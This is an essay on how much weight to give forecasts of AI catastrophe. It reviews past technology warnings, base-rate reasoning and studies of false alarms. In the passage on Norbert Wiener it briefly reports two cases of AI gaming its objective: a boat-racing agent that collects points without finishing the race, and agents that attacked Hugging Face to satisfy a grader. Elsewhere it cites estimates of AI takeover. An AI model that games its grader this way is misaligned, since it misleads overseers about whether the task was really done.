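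Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI Impacts asked about 18 of the same tasks in 2016 and in its later surveys, and the expected date had moved later for 15 of them. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy cites, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The run of underestimates is therefore only a few years old, and forecasters who now correct for it could overestimate progress if it slows.

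### Whose estimates deserve weight

A forecaster's good record on benchmarks mainly supports their forecasts about the first step of the argument for catastrophe, the arrival of very capable AI. The panel's conditional forecasts give a rough idea of how much a surprise about capabilities should change estimates of the risk. The median expert put the chance of mass death by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

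The 2022 tournament offers a more direct test. The institute found no significant correlation between how much forecasters worried about extinction and how accurate they were on short-term questions. Greater accuracy among the most worried would have been some reason to trust their worry. The result isn't surprising, since most of the 38 settled questions had nothing to do with AI takeover. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030, after several of the dates that people such as Christiano have given.

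There are good reasons to discount insiders' estimates of catastrophe. People who already believe that AI is extremely dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a high average estimate among them partly reflects who enters the field. They also read the same essays and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters. Their expertise covers how models are built and trained, but a forecast of extinction also depends on war, politics and biology. Even on their own subject, the leaders of AI companies have tended to predict advances sooner than they happened.

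Superforecasters don't have these particular biases, but their skill at finding similar past events and adjusting the base rate helps less here, because no past event is much like the arrival of superintelligence. Their estimate of 0.38% also dates from before ChatGPT, and they have since underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried than most, wrote that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as the specialists he met. If he was right, some of the tournament's specialists weren't much better informed than the superforecasters, and the gap between the two groups' estimates is weak evidence of what expertise would add.

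Insiders' forecasts deserve the most weight on the speed of progress. Insiders work with models that the public hasn't seen, and in the past two years their forecasts have been more accurate than anyone else's. A government planning for the next few years would do better to take their dates for new capabilities and add a year than to rely on the median researcher's forecast. The same record can't justify adopting their probability of extinction, but researchers who had hardly thought about the matter also gave 5%, so it is hard to dismiss the concern as peculiar to one social circle.

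Averaging the groups' forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.38% and another gives 10%. Their ordinary average is 5.2%, which mostly reflects the second forecast. Their geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way wherever it falls on the scale, is 1.9%. Forecasters use both methods, and choosing one over the other changes the answer here by a factor of almost three without adding any information about AI.

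## Past public warnings of technological catastrophe and how they turned out

It is too early to check forecasts of AI catastrophe, but people have warned of catastrophes from other technologies for decades, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Some warnings extended a trend, as forecasters now do with time horizons, while others described a *mechanism*, a chain of causes by which a technology would do harm.

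A warning was *wrong* if its conditions came about but the harm didn't follow, and *borne out* if the harm happened. The danger was *averted* if people changed course and the harm would otherwise have happened. A warning is *unresolved* if its deadline hasn't passed or its conditions have never arisen. Wrong warnings and averted dangers are easy to confuse because neither ends in catastrophe. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what would have happened without the response, such as measurements of the cause or the experience of places that did little.

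### Warnings that extended a trend

In December 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow gave a speech to American scientists, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He warned that unless the nuclear powers accepted limits on their weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing them, the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. In that case, he said, China and several other countries would have bombs within six years at most, and it was certain that some of the world's bombs would go off within ten.

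He based this warning on two claims. The first was that a dozen or more countries could equip themselves with nuclear weapons in about six years, and he thought that even experts tended to overestimate how long it would take. The second was that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness.

China did test a bomb in 1964, and the world's stockpile nearly doubled during the 1960s. A bomber broke up over North Carolina less than a month after the speech and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. But no nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war in the ten years after the speech, and none has since.

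The number of countries with nuclear weapons grew much more slowly than the number able to build them. Snow had treated the ability to build a bomb as if it led almost automatically to building one, but many capable countries, such as Sweden, decided against it, and most governments eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States also began fitting its weapons with coded locks.

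Snow's defenders can reply that the condition of his forecast was never fully met. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they kept testing underground, and the arms race that Snow feared went on. His forecast was therefore wrong, though the danger may have been real. A 99% chance of an explosion within ten years implies a chance of about 37% each year. If the chance were 1% a year, there would be a 52% chance of no explosion from 1960 to 2026.

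The best-known failure is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the first edition as predicting that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". The 1971 revised edition moved the deadline to the end of the 1980s.

Ehrlich emphasised how quickly the population was doubling. A doubling had once taken about a thousand years, then 200, then 80, and by 1970 it took about 35. He calculated that 900 more years of growth at that rate would put about 100 people on every square yard of the Earth's surface, including the sea. He called the assumption of continued growth absurd and used it only to show that growth had to stop. His near-term forecast relied on a further claim, that food production in poor countries was already falling behind population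 growth. He thought the Green Revolution's new varieties of wheat and rice would provide "only a decade or two" of extra time at best.

The number of people who starved depends partly on the definition of starvation. Ehrlich pointed out that hungry people usually die of disease before they starve, and he quoted an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year. At that rate, hundreds of millions would have died over two decades even if conditions had not worsened. But he had also predicted that the world's death rate would rise substantially, and it instead fell by about a quarter between 1970 and 1990. Famines in those decades, including those in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, killed millions of people, not hundreds of millions.

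The population grew almost as fast as the trend implied. There were about 3.7 billion people in 1970, and doubling every 35 years would have given 5.5 billion by 1990. The actual figure was 5.3 billion. Food production, however, departed from Ehrlich's expectations. The world's grain harvest grew by about 60% in those twenty years, thanks to the new varieties, fertiliser and irrigation, while the population grew by 44%.

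Falling birth rates made a big difference only later. If the world's population had kept doubling every 35 years, it would now be about 11 billion rather than a little over eight billion. Ehrlich had seen no sign that people in poor countries were starting to have smaller families, but in most of those countries they did.

According to a summary on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, Ehrlich conceded that he had overstated his case and underestimated the Green Revolution, but said falling birth rates had also helped prevent famine. Falling birth rates can't explain much of what happened before 1990, because the population had grown almost as fast as he expected. They also fell in countries that didn't follow his advice. In Brazil, where the government never ran a campaign to reduce births, women had about six children each in 1960 and have fewer than two today.

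Some people still don't accept that Ehrlich was wrong. The Conversation's *A long fuse* argues that population growth is still a threat. On the Environment & Society Portal, Ehrlich and his wife Anne defend *The Population Bomb*, despite its flaws, as a useful way to look at present crises. Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s and 1980s was still wrong, even though growth on a finite planet must eventually stop.

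A mistaken warning can also do harm. Ehrlich wanted governments to control population by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, writes that Ehrlich wanted the United States to help India with coercive sterilisation, and that India sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation. India's government had promoted birth control since 1952, so Ehrlich's book did not start the policy, but fear of overpopulation helped people justify coercive measures.

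### What The Limits to Growth said

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) made more careful claims than Ehrlich did, though the two are often grouped together. Meadows and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, carried out the study for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and businesspeople. Their computer model linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources, so that growth in one affected the others. They concluded that if the trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industry.

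Many people remember the book for a table of natural resources instead. It showed how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially:

years left = ln(1 + r × s) / r

Here, s is the number of years the reserves would last at the current rate of use, and r is the yearly growth in use. Oil reserves would last 31 years at the 1970 rate, but only 20 if use grew by 3.9% a year.

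| Resource | Years left at constant use | Years left if use keeps growing | The same, with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

Critics later added the resource lifetimes listed in a table in *The Limits to Growth* to the book's publication year, 1972, and said that it had predicted that gold would run out by 1981 and oil by 1992. But Meadows and colleagues had warned that actual supplies would depend on prices, new mining technology and substitutes, and the table also had a column for much larger reserves. Their main scenario, the "standard run", assumed enough of every resource to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, rather than the short lifetimes the critics cited.

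In the standard run, industry eventually has to spend so much on extracting scarce resources that it can't replace its worn-out equipment. Industrial output collapses, and population falls later as food and health services fail. Doubling the resources only postpones the collapse, which then comes from pollution. Adding pollution control leads to a food shortage instead. Meadows and colleagues said the exact timing had no meaning and that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". Other scenarios, in which people deliberately limit growth, end in stability.

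*Futures Terrible and Terrific*, a 1989 Los Angeles Times article by one of the book's authors, repeated that *The Limits to Growth* contained no predictions, only 12 possible futures. This is true of the individual scenarios but not of the whole book. Meadows and colleagues also made a confident conditional forecast that, without major changes, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century".

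The resource table shows how a trend can mislead. Reserves are only the part of a resource that companies have found and can extract at a profit. When prices rise, companies search harder, and deposits that were too expensive to extract become profitable. Since 1970, the world has burned roughly three times that year's oil reserves, yet known reserves have more than tripled. Oil consumption also grew much more slowly after the price shocks of the 1970s.

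The main forecast of *The Limits to Growth* is still unresolved. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared several of the book's scenarios with real data. Growth stops within about a decade in the two that fitted best, but only one of them ends in a collapse. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model to fit the data better and again got a collapse beginning in the coming decade, with somewhat later peaks than in the original. A good fit so far is weak evidence of a collapse, because the scenarios were similar while everything was still growing, and Herrington found that the differences in fit were rarely large. The 2030s should provide a much better test.

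### Warnings that rested on a mechanism

Russell and Einstein (1955), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto on Nuclear Weapons*, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They gave no date and didn't predict such a war. Russell, a philosopher, presented the statement in London on 9 July, a few months after Einstein's death. All but two of the signatories were Nobel laureates, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*.

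The mechanism was radioactive fallout. A hydrogen bomb exploded near the ground throws radioactive particles high into the air, which then fall over a wide area as dust or rain. An American test in 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. The signatories admitted that nobody knew how far the particles from a large war would spread, and reported that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest.

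The manifesto asked governments to renounce war, but they did not. It did lead to a 1957 conference of scientists in the Canadian village of Pugwash, as Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) recounts. The organisation that grew out of the conference brought Soviet and Western scientists together throughout the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Its meetings probably helped with arms control, but nobody can say whether they prevented a war. Fear of retaliation or luck may have mattered more.

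The claim about extinction is also untested. Since the 1980s, scientists have worried less about worldwide fallout than about smoke from burning cities, which could block sunlight and ruin harvests. A 2022 study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Billions would still survive, and RAND's study of AI found no plausible way for a nuclear war to kill everyone. These findings make extinction seem less likely, but they don't refute the signatories, who wrote only that it might possibly happen.

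The clearest success began with refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then in common use as coolants and propellants. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack the ozone that shields life from that light:

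Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom that starts the first reaction reappears at the end of the second, so it can destroy one ozone molecule after another. Molina and Rowland calculated that if industry kept releasing CFCs at the same rate, their concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time. They also warned that any damage would get worse for some time after people cut emissions, because the gases take years to rise and decades to break down.

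Molina and Rowland had the basic mechanism of ozone loss right, but they gave no date for a disaster, underestimated how severe the damage could be, and did not foresee its most dramatic form. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles caused the loss. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and had acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacted with particles in the stratosphere.

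The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a commentary on the two chemists' work, describes how concern led to an international convention in 1985 and an agreement to control emissions in September 1987. That agreement, the Montreal Protocol, at first required only partial cuts, but governments later tightened it into a near-complete phase-out. This was easier because few companies made CFCs and they could develop substitutes.

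The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, though the weather obscures the trend from year to year. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. A NASA scientist quoted by NOAA estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

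The evidence that people averted the danger to the ozone layer is unusually good. Scientists can measure the chemicals and test their reactions in a laboratory, so they can calculate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In a 2009 simulation by NASA researchers, unrestricted growth in CFCs destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. The warning also proved partly correct, because the ozone hole appeared before governments had done enough.

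### Genetic engineering and the Year 2000 fault

In July 1974, a month after Molina and Rowland published their results, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Berg's group feared that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from tumour-causing animal viruses, might escape and infect people. The group described the danger as potential and gave no date or probability.

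Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some experiments required weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside it. The US government issued its own guidelines the following year.

No known epidemic has come from this research. The safety rules might explain this, but the government relaxed them substantially within a few years, and the work expanded enormously without the harm that Berg's group had feared. Experiments also found that tumour virus DNA was much less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. The hazard was therefore probably much smaller than the group had thought. James Watson, who had signed the appeal, came to regard it as a mistake. Others defend it as a way to gain time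 with little sacrifice when nobody knew the size of the danger, and they can be right even if the danger turned out to be small. Neither view settles whether someone could use today's far more powerful methods to create a pandemic.

The Year 2000 computer fault had a precise mechanism and an exact date. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. The consultant Peter de Jager brought the problem to wide attention in 1993 with his article "Doomsday 2000". Most specialists expected failures in billing, payroll and other record-keeping systems, but some commentators predicted power cuts, bank runs and a breakdown of public order.

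Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide on repairs for the Year 2000 computer bug, including about $100 billion in the United States. When 2000 came, there were few serious failures. One of the worst was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 of them got the wrong result in a screening test for Down's syndrome.

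The best evidence that the danger of the Y2K bug was exaggerated is that Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing late or spent comparatively little, yet had no more trouble than the countries that prepared most thoroughly. The Australian economist John Quiggin found the same for many schools and small businesses. He argued that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

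This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the countries that spent little also relied less on old computer systems. They could also use software that American companies had already corrected, and learn from repairs that others had paid for. Programmers did find real faults, fixing large numbers of programs that failed when they set the date forward. This probably averted many costly breakdowns, especially in banks and government offices with old software. But the predictions of social collapse were wrong. If the faults could have brought down whole societies, the least prepared countries should have suffered much more than they did.

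### Machines that copy themselves and black holes

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, might escape and consume living things faster than anyone could stop them. People came to call this possibility "grey goo". If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 69 billion after ten hours and 36 doublings. In under two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, provided they didn't run out of material. Drexler's mechanism was precise, but no one had shown that it would work.

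Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because in each, a small mistake or a single malicious person might release something that reproduces. He proposed that people give up research they considered too dangerous. Governments instead greatly increased their funding for nanotechnology, though little of it went to self-copying machines.

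Nobody has built the self-copying machines that Drexler warned about. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that atoms are too sticky and mechanical fingers too bulky for Drexler's method to work as described, and Drexler disputed this. Bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves, but limited food and competition from other organisms have kept them from consuming the planet. Drexler now considers an accidental release much less likely than he first did. In 2004 he and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, wrote that it was unlikely because nanotechnology factories wouldn't need free-roaming copiers. They still thought somebody might build one deliberately, so the warning remains unresolved.

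In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. Some speculative theories allowed such black holes to form, but physicists expected them to evaporate almost instantly. To cause a disaster, the black holes would have had to last and then grow fast enough to be dangerous.

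A panel of physicists answered that cosmic rays hit the Earth with even more energy than the collider would produce, and had already caused as many collisions as about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes without destroying the planet. Critics objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied that very dense stars would have trapped even the fast ones, and those stars still exist.

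The court dismissed the case and the collider went ahead. It has operated for more than 15 years without producing a detectable black hole, so the warning was wrong. In 2008, Toby Ord and two colleagues argued that when experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance of a mistake in their argument may be much larger than the probability they calculated. This is a good reason to want independent safety arguments, which the evidence from dense stars helped to provide, but it isn't evidence that the collider was dangerous.

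### Earlier warnings about AI

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, published an early warning about AI in the journal *Science* in May 1960. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. Wiener concluded that machines could surpass their makers in some respects and might act too fast for people to step in. He therefore thought it essential to be sure that a machine's purpose was the one its makers really wanted.

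Wiener compared the danger to old stories in which magic grants a wish literally. In one, a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. His modern example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring the games didn't match what its country wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and can only carry out its programmers' intentions.

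Wiener gave no date for his warning. The mechanism he described, in which a machine pursues the goal it was given rather than the one people meant, has since appeared on a small scale. An AI playing a boat-racing game collected points instead of finishing the race, and agents attacked Hugging Face to satisfy a grader. Samuel was right that such systems don't need a will, but wrong that they would only do what their makers intended. Whether the same mechanism could cause a catastrophe is still unresolved.

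In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company published a small version but held back the largest because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI had been more tentative, calling its decision an experiment and saying it wasn't sure the decision was right.

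OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built and published a similar model. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. GPT-2 did little harm, partly because its writing soon wandered off the subject. People have since used much better models for all the misuses OpenAI had warned about, though these harms fall far short of a catastrophe.

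### Sorting the cases

| Warning | Predicted harm and date | Basis | Best classification | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Einstein, 1955 | Possible extinction in a nuclear war; no date | Mechanism | Unresolved | Whether arms control prevented a war |
| Wiener, 1960 | Machines pursue the wrong purpose too fast for people to stop them; no date | Mechanism | Borne out on a small scale | Whether small failures point to large ones |
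| Snow, 1960 | Nuclear explosions within ten years, unless the powers agree on limits | Trend | Wrong | Whether the 1963 treaty met his condition |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s, later extended to the 1980s | Trend | Wrong | Whether lower birth rates averted famine |
| Meadows and colleagues, 1972 | Growth ends by about 2070 without major changes | Trend | Unresolved | Whether they made a prediction |
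| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Growing loss of ozone; no date | Mechanism | Averted, after some damage | Very little |
| Berg and others, 1974 | Possible new diseases; no date | Mechanism | Wrong about the size of the hazard | Whether safety rules prevented harm |
| Drexler, 1986, and Joy, 2000 | Runaway self-copying machines; no date | Mechanism | Unresolved | Whether anyone could build them |
| Year 2000 fault | Computer failures on 1 January 2000 | Mechanism | Averted, though fears of collapse were wrong | How much of the spending was necessary |
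| Collider critics, 2008 | The Earth destroyed once collisions began | Mechanism | Wrong | Very little |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Misuse of GPT-2; no date | Mechanism | Borne out, but by later models | Whether the delay achieved anything |

By this count, four warnings were wrong, two dangers were averted, two warnings were partly borne out and three are unresolved. The totals depend heavily on how much credit the responses to the warnings deserve. If arms control, lower birth rates and laboratory safety rules all worked, the count becomes six dangers averted and only one warning wrong. If the Year 2000 repairs were mostly unnecessary and the rest of the table is right, it becomes one averted and five wrong. Only the ozone case has measurements good enough to rule out the possibility that the response was unnecessary.

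## What past warnings can show about warnings of AI catastrophe

Many sceptics argue from failures such as Ehrlich's that predictions of doom have a long record of being wrong, so a new one deserves a low probability before anyone looks at its details.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". Since the First World War, he writes, people have expected bombing, fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to destroy civilisation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century, and Europe recovered.

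Landau-Taylor also offers an explanation of why such fears spread. Each begins with a sound argument that something extreme, such as covering the whole Earth in radioactive cobalt, would be fatal. Campaigners then jump to claiming that it will happen within a decade or two. If people in industrial societies would fear some technological apocalypse whether or not one was coming, the popularity of the fear is no evidence that the danger is real. Long lists of signatures on statements about AI should then persuade nobody unless the signatories have good arguments. He accepts that each prediction needs judging on its merits, so he isn't claiming that the record of past warnings refutes any of them.

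Big Think is harsher, comparing Yudkowsky to Ehrlich, who at 90 still believed that his only mistake had been the dates.

### A simple estimate

Suppose a sceptic lists 20 comparable warnings of human extinction, none of which came true. A formula known as Laplace's rule of succession, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a record into a probability for the next case:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

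Here n is the number of past cases and s is the number in which the event happened. With no extinctions in 20 cases, the formula gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. It assumes at first that every underlying chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then adjusts for the past cases. The result is never zero, which is sensible because 20 cases without an extinction can't show that extinction is impossible. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the critics' point that the base rate for human extinction is zero, but treats it as only mildly comforting.

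An estimate of 4.5% is not low enough to dismiss the risk, and it is close to the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in the surveys. But it depends heavily on the choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases that the new one is compared with.

| Past cases | Number without an extinction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings whose feared conditions definitely came about, if the particle collider is the only one | 1 | 33% for the next warning |
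| Comparable warnings about technology | 20 | 4.5% for the next warning |
| The same, with 180 religious prophecies added | 200 | 0.5% for the next warning |
| Years since the first nuclear weapons | 81 | 11% for the next ten years |
| Years since modern humans appeared | About 300,000 | 0.003% for the next ten years |

Every row uses the same rule and contains no extinctions, yet the highest estimate is about 10,000 times the lowest. A sceptic can defend using the long history of the species because it is the largest sample, and a believer can answer that nobody was building superintelligence for nearly all of it, but the formula doesn't resolve their disagreement.

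When there are few cases, the starting assumption also largely determines the result. With no past cases, the rule gives 50% for any claim, however implausible. Someone who started with a 1% estimate, held as firmly as if she had already seen about 100 cases, would end up at 0.8% after the 20 failures.

The rule also treats the cases as separate trials with the same underlying chance. Several of Landau-Taylor's examples concern the same event, a nuclear war, which hasn't happened, so they hardly count as trials. He agrees that technology becomes more destructive over time, so the underlying chance may be rising.

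The fact that all 20 warnings of extinction were wrong is very strong evidence that such warnings aren't usually right, but almost no evidence that they are right less than 2% of the time. If each warning had a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 would be wrong is about one in a million. At 10% each it is 12%, and at 2% each it is 67%.

### Could the record contain an extinction?

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that the failure of past predictions of human extinction shouldn't reassure anybody, because any surviving civilisation will find that its past predictions of extinction were wrong, however much danger it was in.

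The essay relies on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural disasters. In its example, a volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening, and humans would have only a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets facing this danger, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have had one. Inhabitants who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

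Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of low risk, because people are more likely to survive where the risk is low. He argues that this cancels out the bias from observing only histories that people survived, so a long enough record remains a reliable guide to the risk.

A hypothetical example shows why. In 1,000 safe worlds, each of 20 new technologies has a 1% chance of causing extinction, while in 1,000 dangerous worlds the chance is 20%. About 818 of the safe worlds survive all 20 technologies, but only about 12 of the dangerous ones do. All the surviving worlds have the same record of no extinctions, and nearly 99% of them are safe worlds.

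In the comments on the essay about failed apocalypses, one defender of the original argument objects that observers will see no extinctions, however common extinctions are. That is also true in this example, but the survivors would still be right to think their world was probably safe. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also finds the ordinary way of estimating risks probably sound, though its author admits they may be missing something.

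Thomas's argument is stronger, so observer selection does little to weaken the sceptics' inference. In any case, the bias could hide only extinctions. If past technologies had often come close to killing everyone, some should have killed half of humanity, and survivors would know about it. But a danger that either kills everyone or does no harm would leave no such evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear something close to that.

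### Warnings that people acted on

A prediction can also fail because people acted on it. A presentation for CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. A list of only the disasters that happened would leave out such cases. Landau-Taylor makes a version of this mistake when he writes that the normal operation of industry solved the pollution problem, since he also writes that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory.

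Someone deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know how likely the harm is if nobody acts, so an averted disaster counts as evidence for the warning. If just one of the sceptic's 20 warnings, perhaps the one about nuclear war, had correctly described what would have happened without a response, Laplace's rule would give 2/22, or 9%, twice the original estimate.

The weakness of this argument is that believers can use it to call any failed prediction an averted disaster. Christiano, for example, gives even odds of an AI takeover within three years, assuming development continues as fast as possible. If companies slow down and no takeover follows, he could be right or wrong about what would otherwise have happened. Unlike with CFCs, nobody has a model they could use to find out.

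Memory distorts the record as well. People remember failed predictions of apocalypse because they make good stories, but they soon treat correct warnings as ordinary knowledge. Few people now think of the danger of asbestos as a successful prediction. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 argues that many of the warnings people now mock were partly borne out. One was that machines would put textile workers out of work, which did happen to many handloom weavers. Memory can also favour those who gave warnings, because after a disaster investigators look for the expert who predicted it, and hardly anyone looks up the other experts whose predicted disasters never happened.

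### Studies that count cases

Researchers can reduce these distortions by collecting cases systematically, though much depends on how they choose the cases. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) followed a 2001 volume on hazards to health and the environment. Experts contributed 14 case studies to the earlier volume, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In all of them, early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. Researchers can use such a collection to study how delay does harm, but not to estimate how often warnings are right.

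The editors had also asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched for examples themselves for their chapter of the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of which came from a few works. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the supposed risk and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the risk didn't exist.

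| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics had overlooked other risks from the same source | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, a disease of maize and an expected flu epidemic. In 1976, after swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base and one of them died, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. One reason was a theory that major epidemics came every 11 years, which officials had extrapolated from only three outbreaks, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. About 40 million people got the vaccine, which caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came.

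The count of false alarms is low, four out of 88, partly because the definition covers only warnings that regulators acted on. It therefore leaves out the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. If all 11 alarms that regulators never acted on were baseless, which is doubtful, the total would be 15. Many of the 32 disputed risks may also turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner count the food additive monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe, and they acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their study is still good evidence that critics of regulation are often too quick to call a warning false.

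The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he took 31 public controversies of 1948–1971 from a list that another researcher had published in 1977. Mazur judged them using later evidence, so neither researcher could pick only the warnings that had come true. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were mistaken. By Laplace's rule, the next warning of this sort would have a 58% chance of being valid, compared with 4.5% based on the sceptic's list of extinction warnings.

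For their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy looked for experts whom officials had ignored and who proved right. Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, by Clarke, gives the example of Ivor van Heerden, who concluded that the levees of New Orleans couldn't withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina. Clarke and Eddy found that officials often dismissed a warning because no such disaster had happened before. Sceptics of AI catastrophe reason the same way when they cite the base rate of extinction.

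Clarke and Eddy's method can't show how often that reasoning is correct, because they left out the cases in which officials were right to ignore someone. A reader of Clarke's article pointed out that anyone could predict economic collapse in every major city and be right about a few. *Book review* (2018) credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average skill at choosing which warnings to investigate, but expresses doubt that they explained how they did it.

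None of these samples is much like a set of extinction warnings. Millions of people may consume a suspect chemical for years, so researchers can compare them with people who don't, and regulators can correct a mistake. Mazur's warnings also only had to identify a real threat to health, whereas a prediction that AI will kill everyone has to be right about a far more extreme outcome, which nobody would survive to study. The 58% figure contradicts the idea that warnings about technology are usually false, but it can't be used as a probability of extinction.

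### What separated sound warnings from unsound ones

The features that distinguished accurate warnings in Mazur's sample may apply to AI better than the percentages do. Warnings more often proved true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or an advocacy group. They also proved true more often when they appeared on their own than during a run of other scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference.

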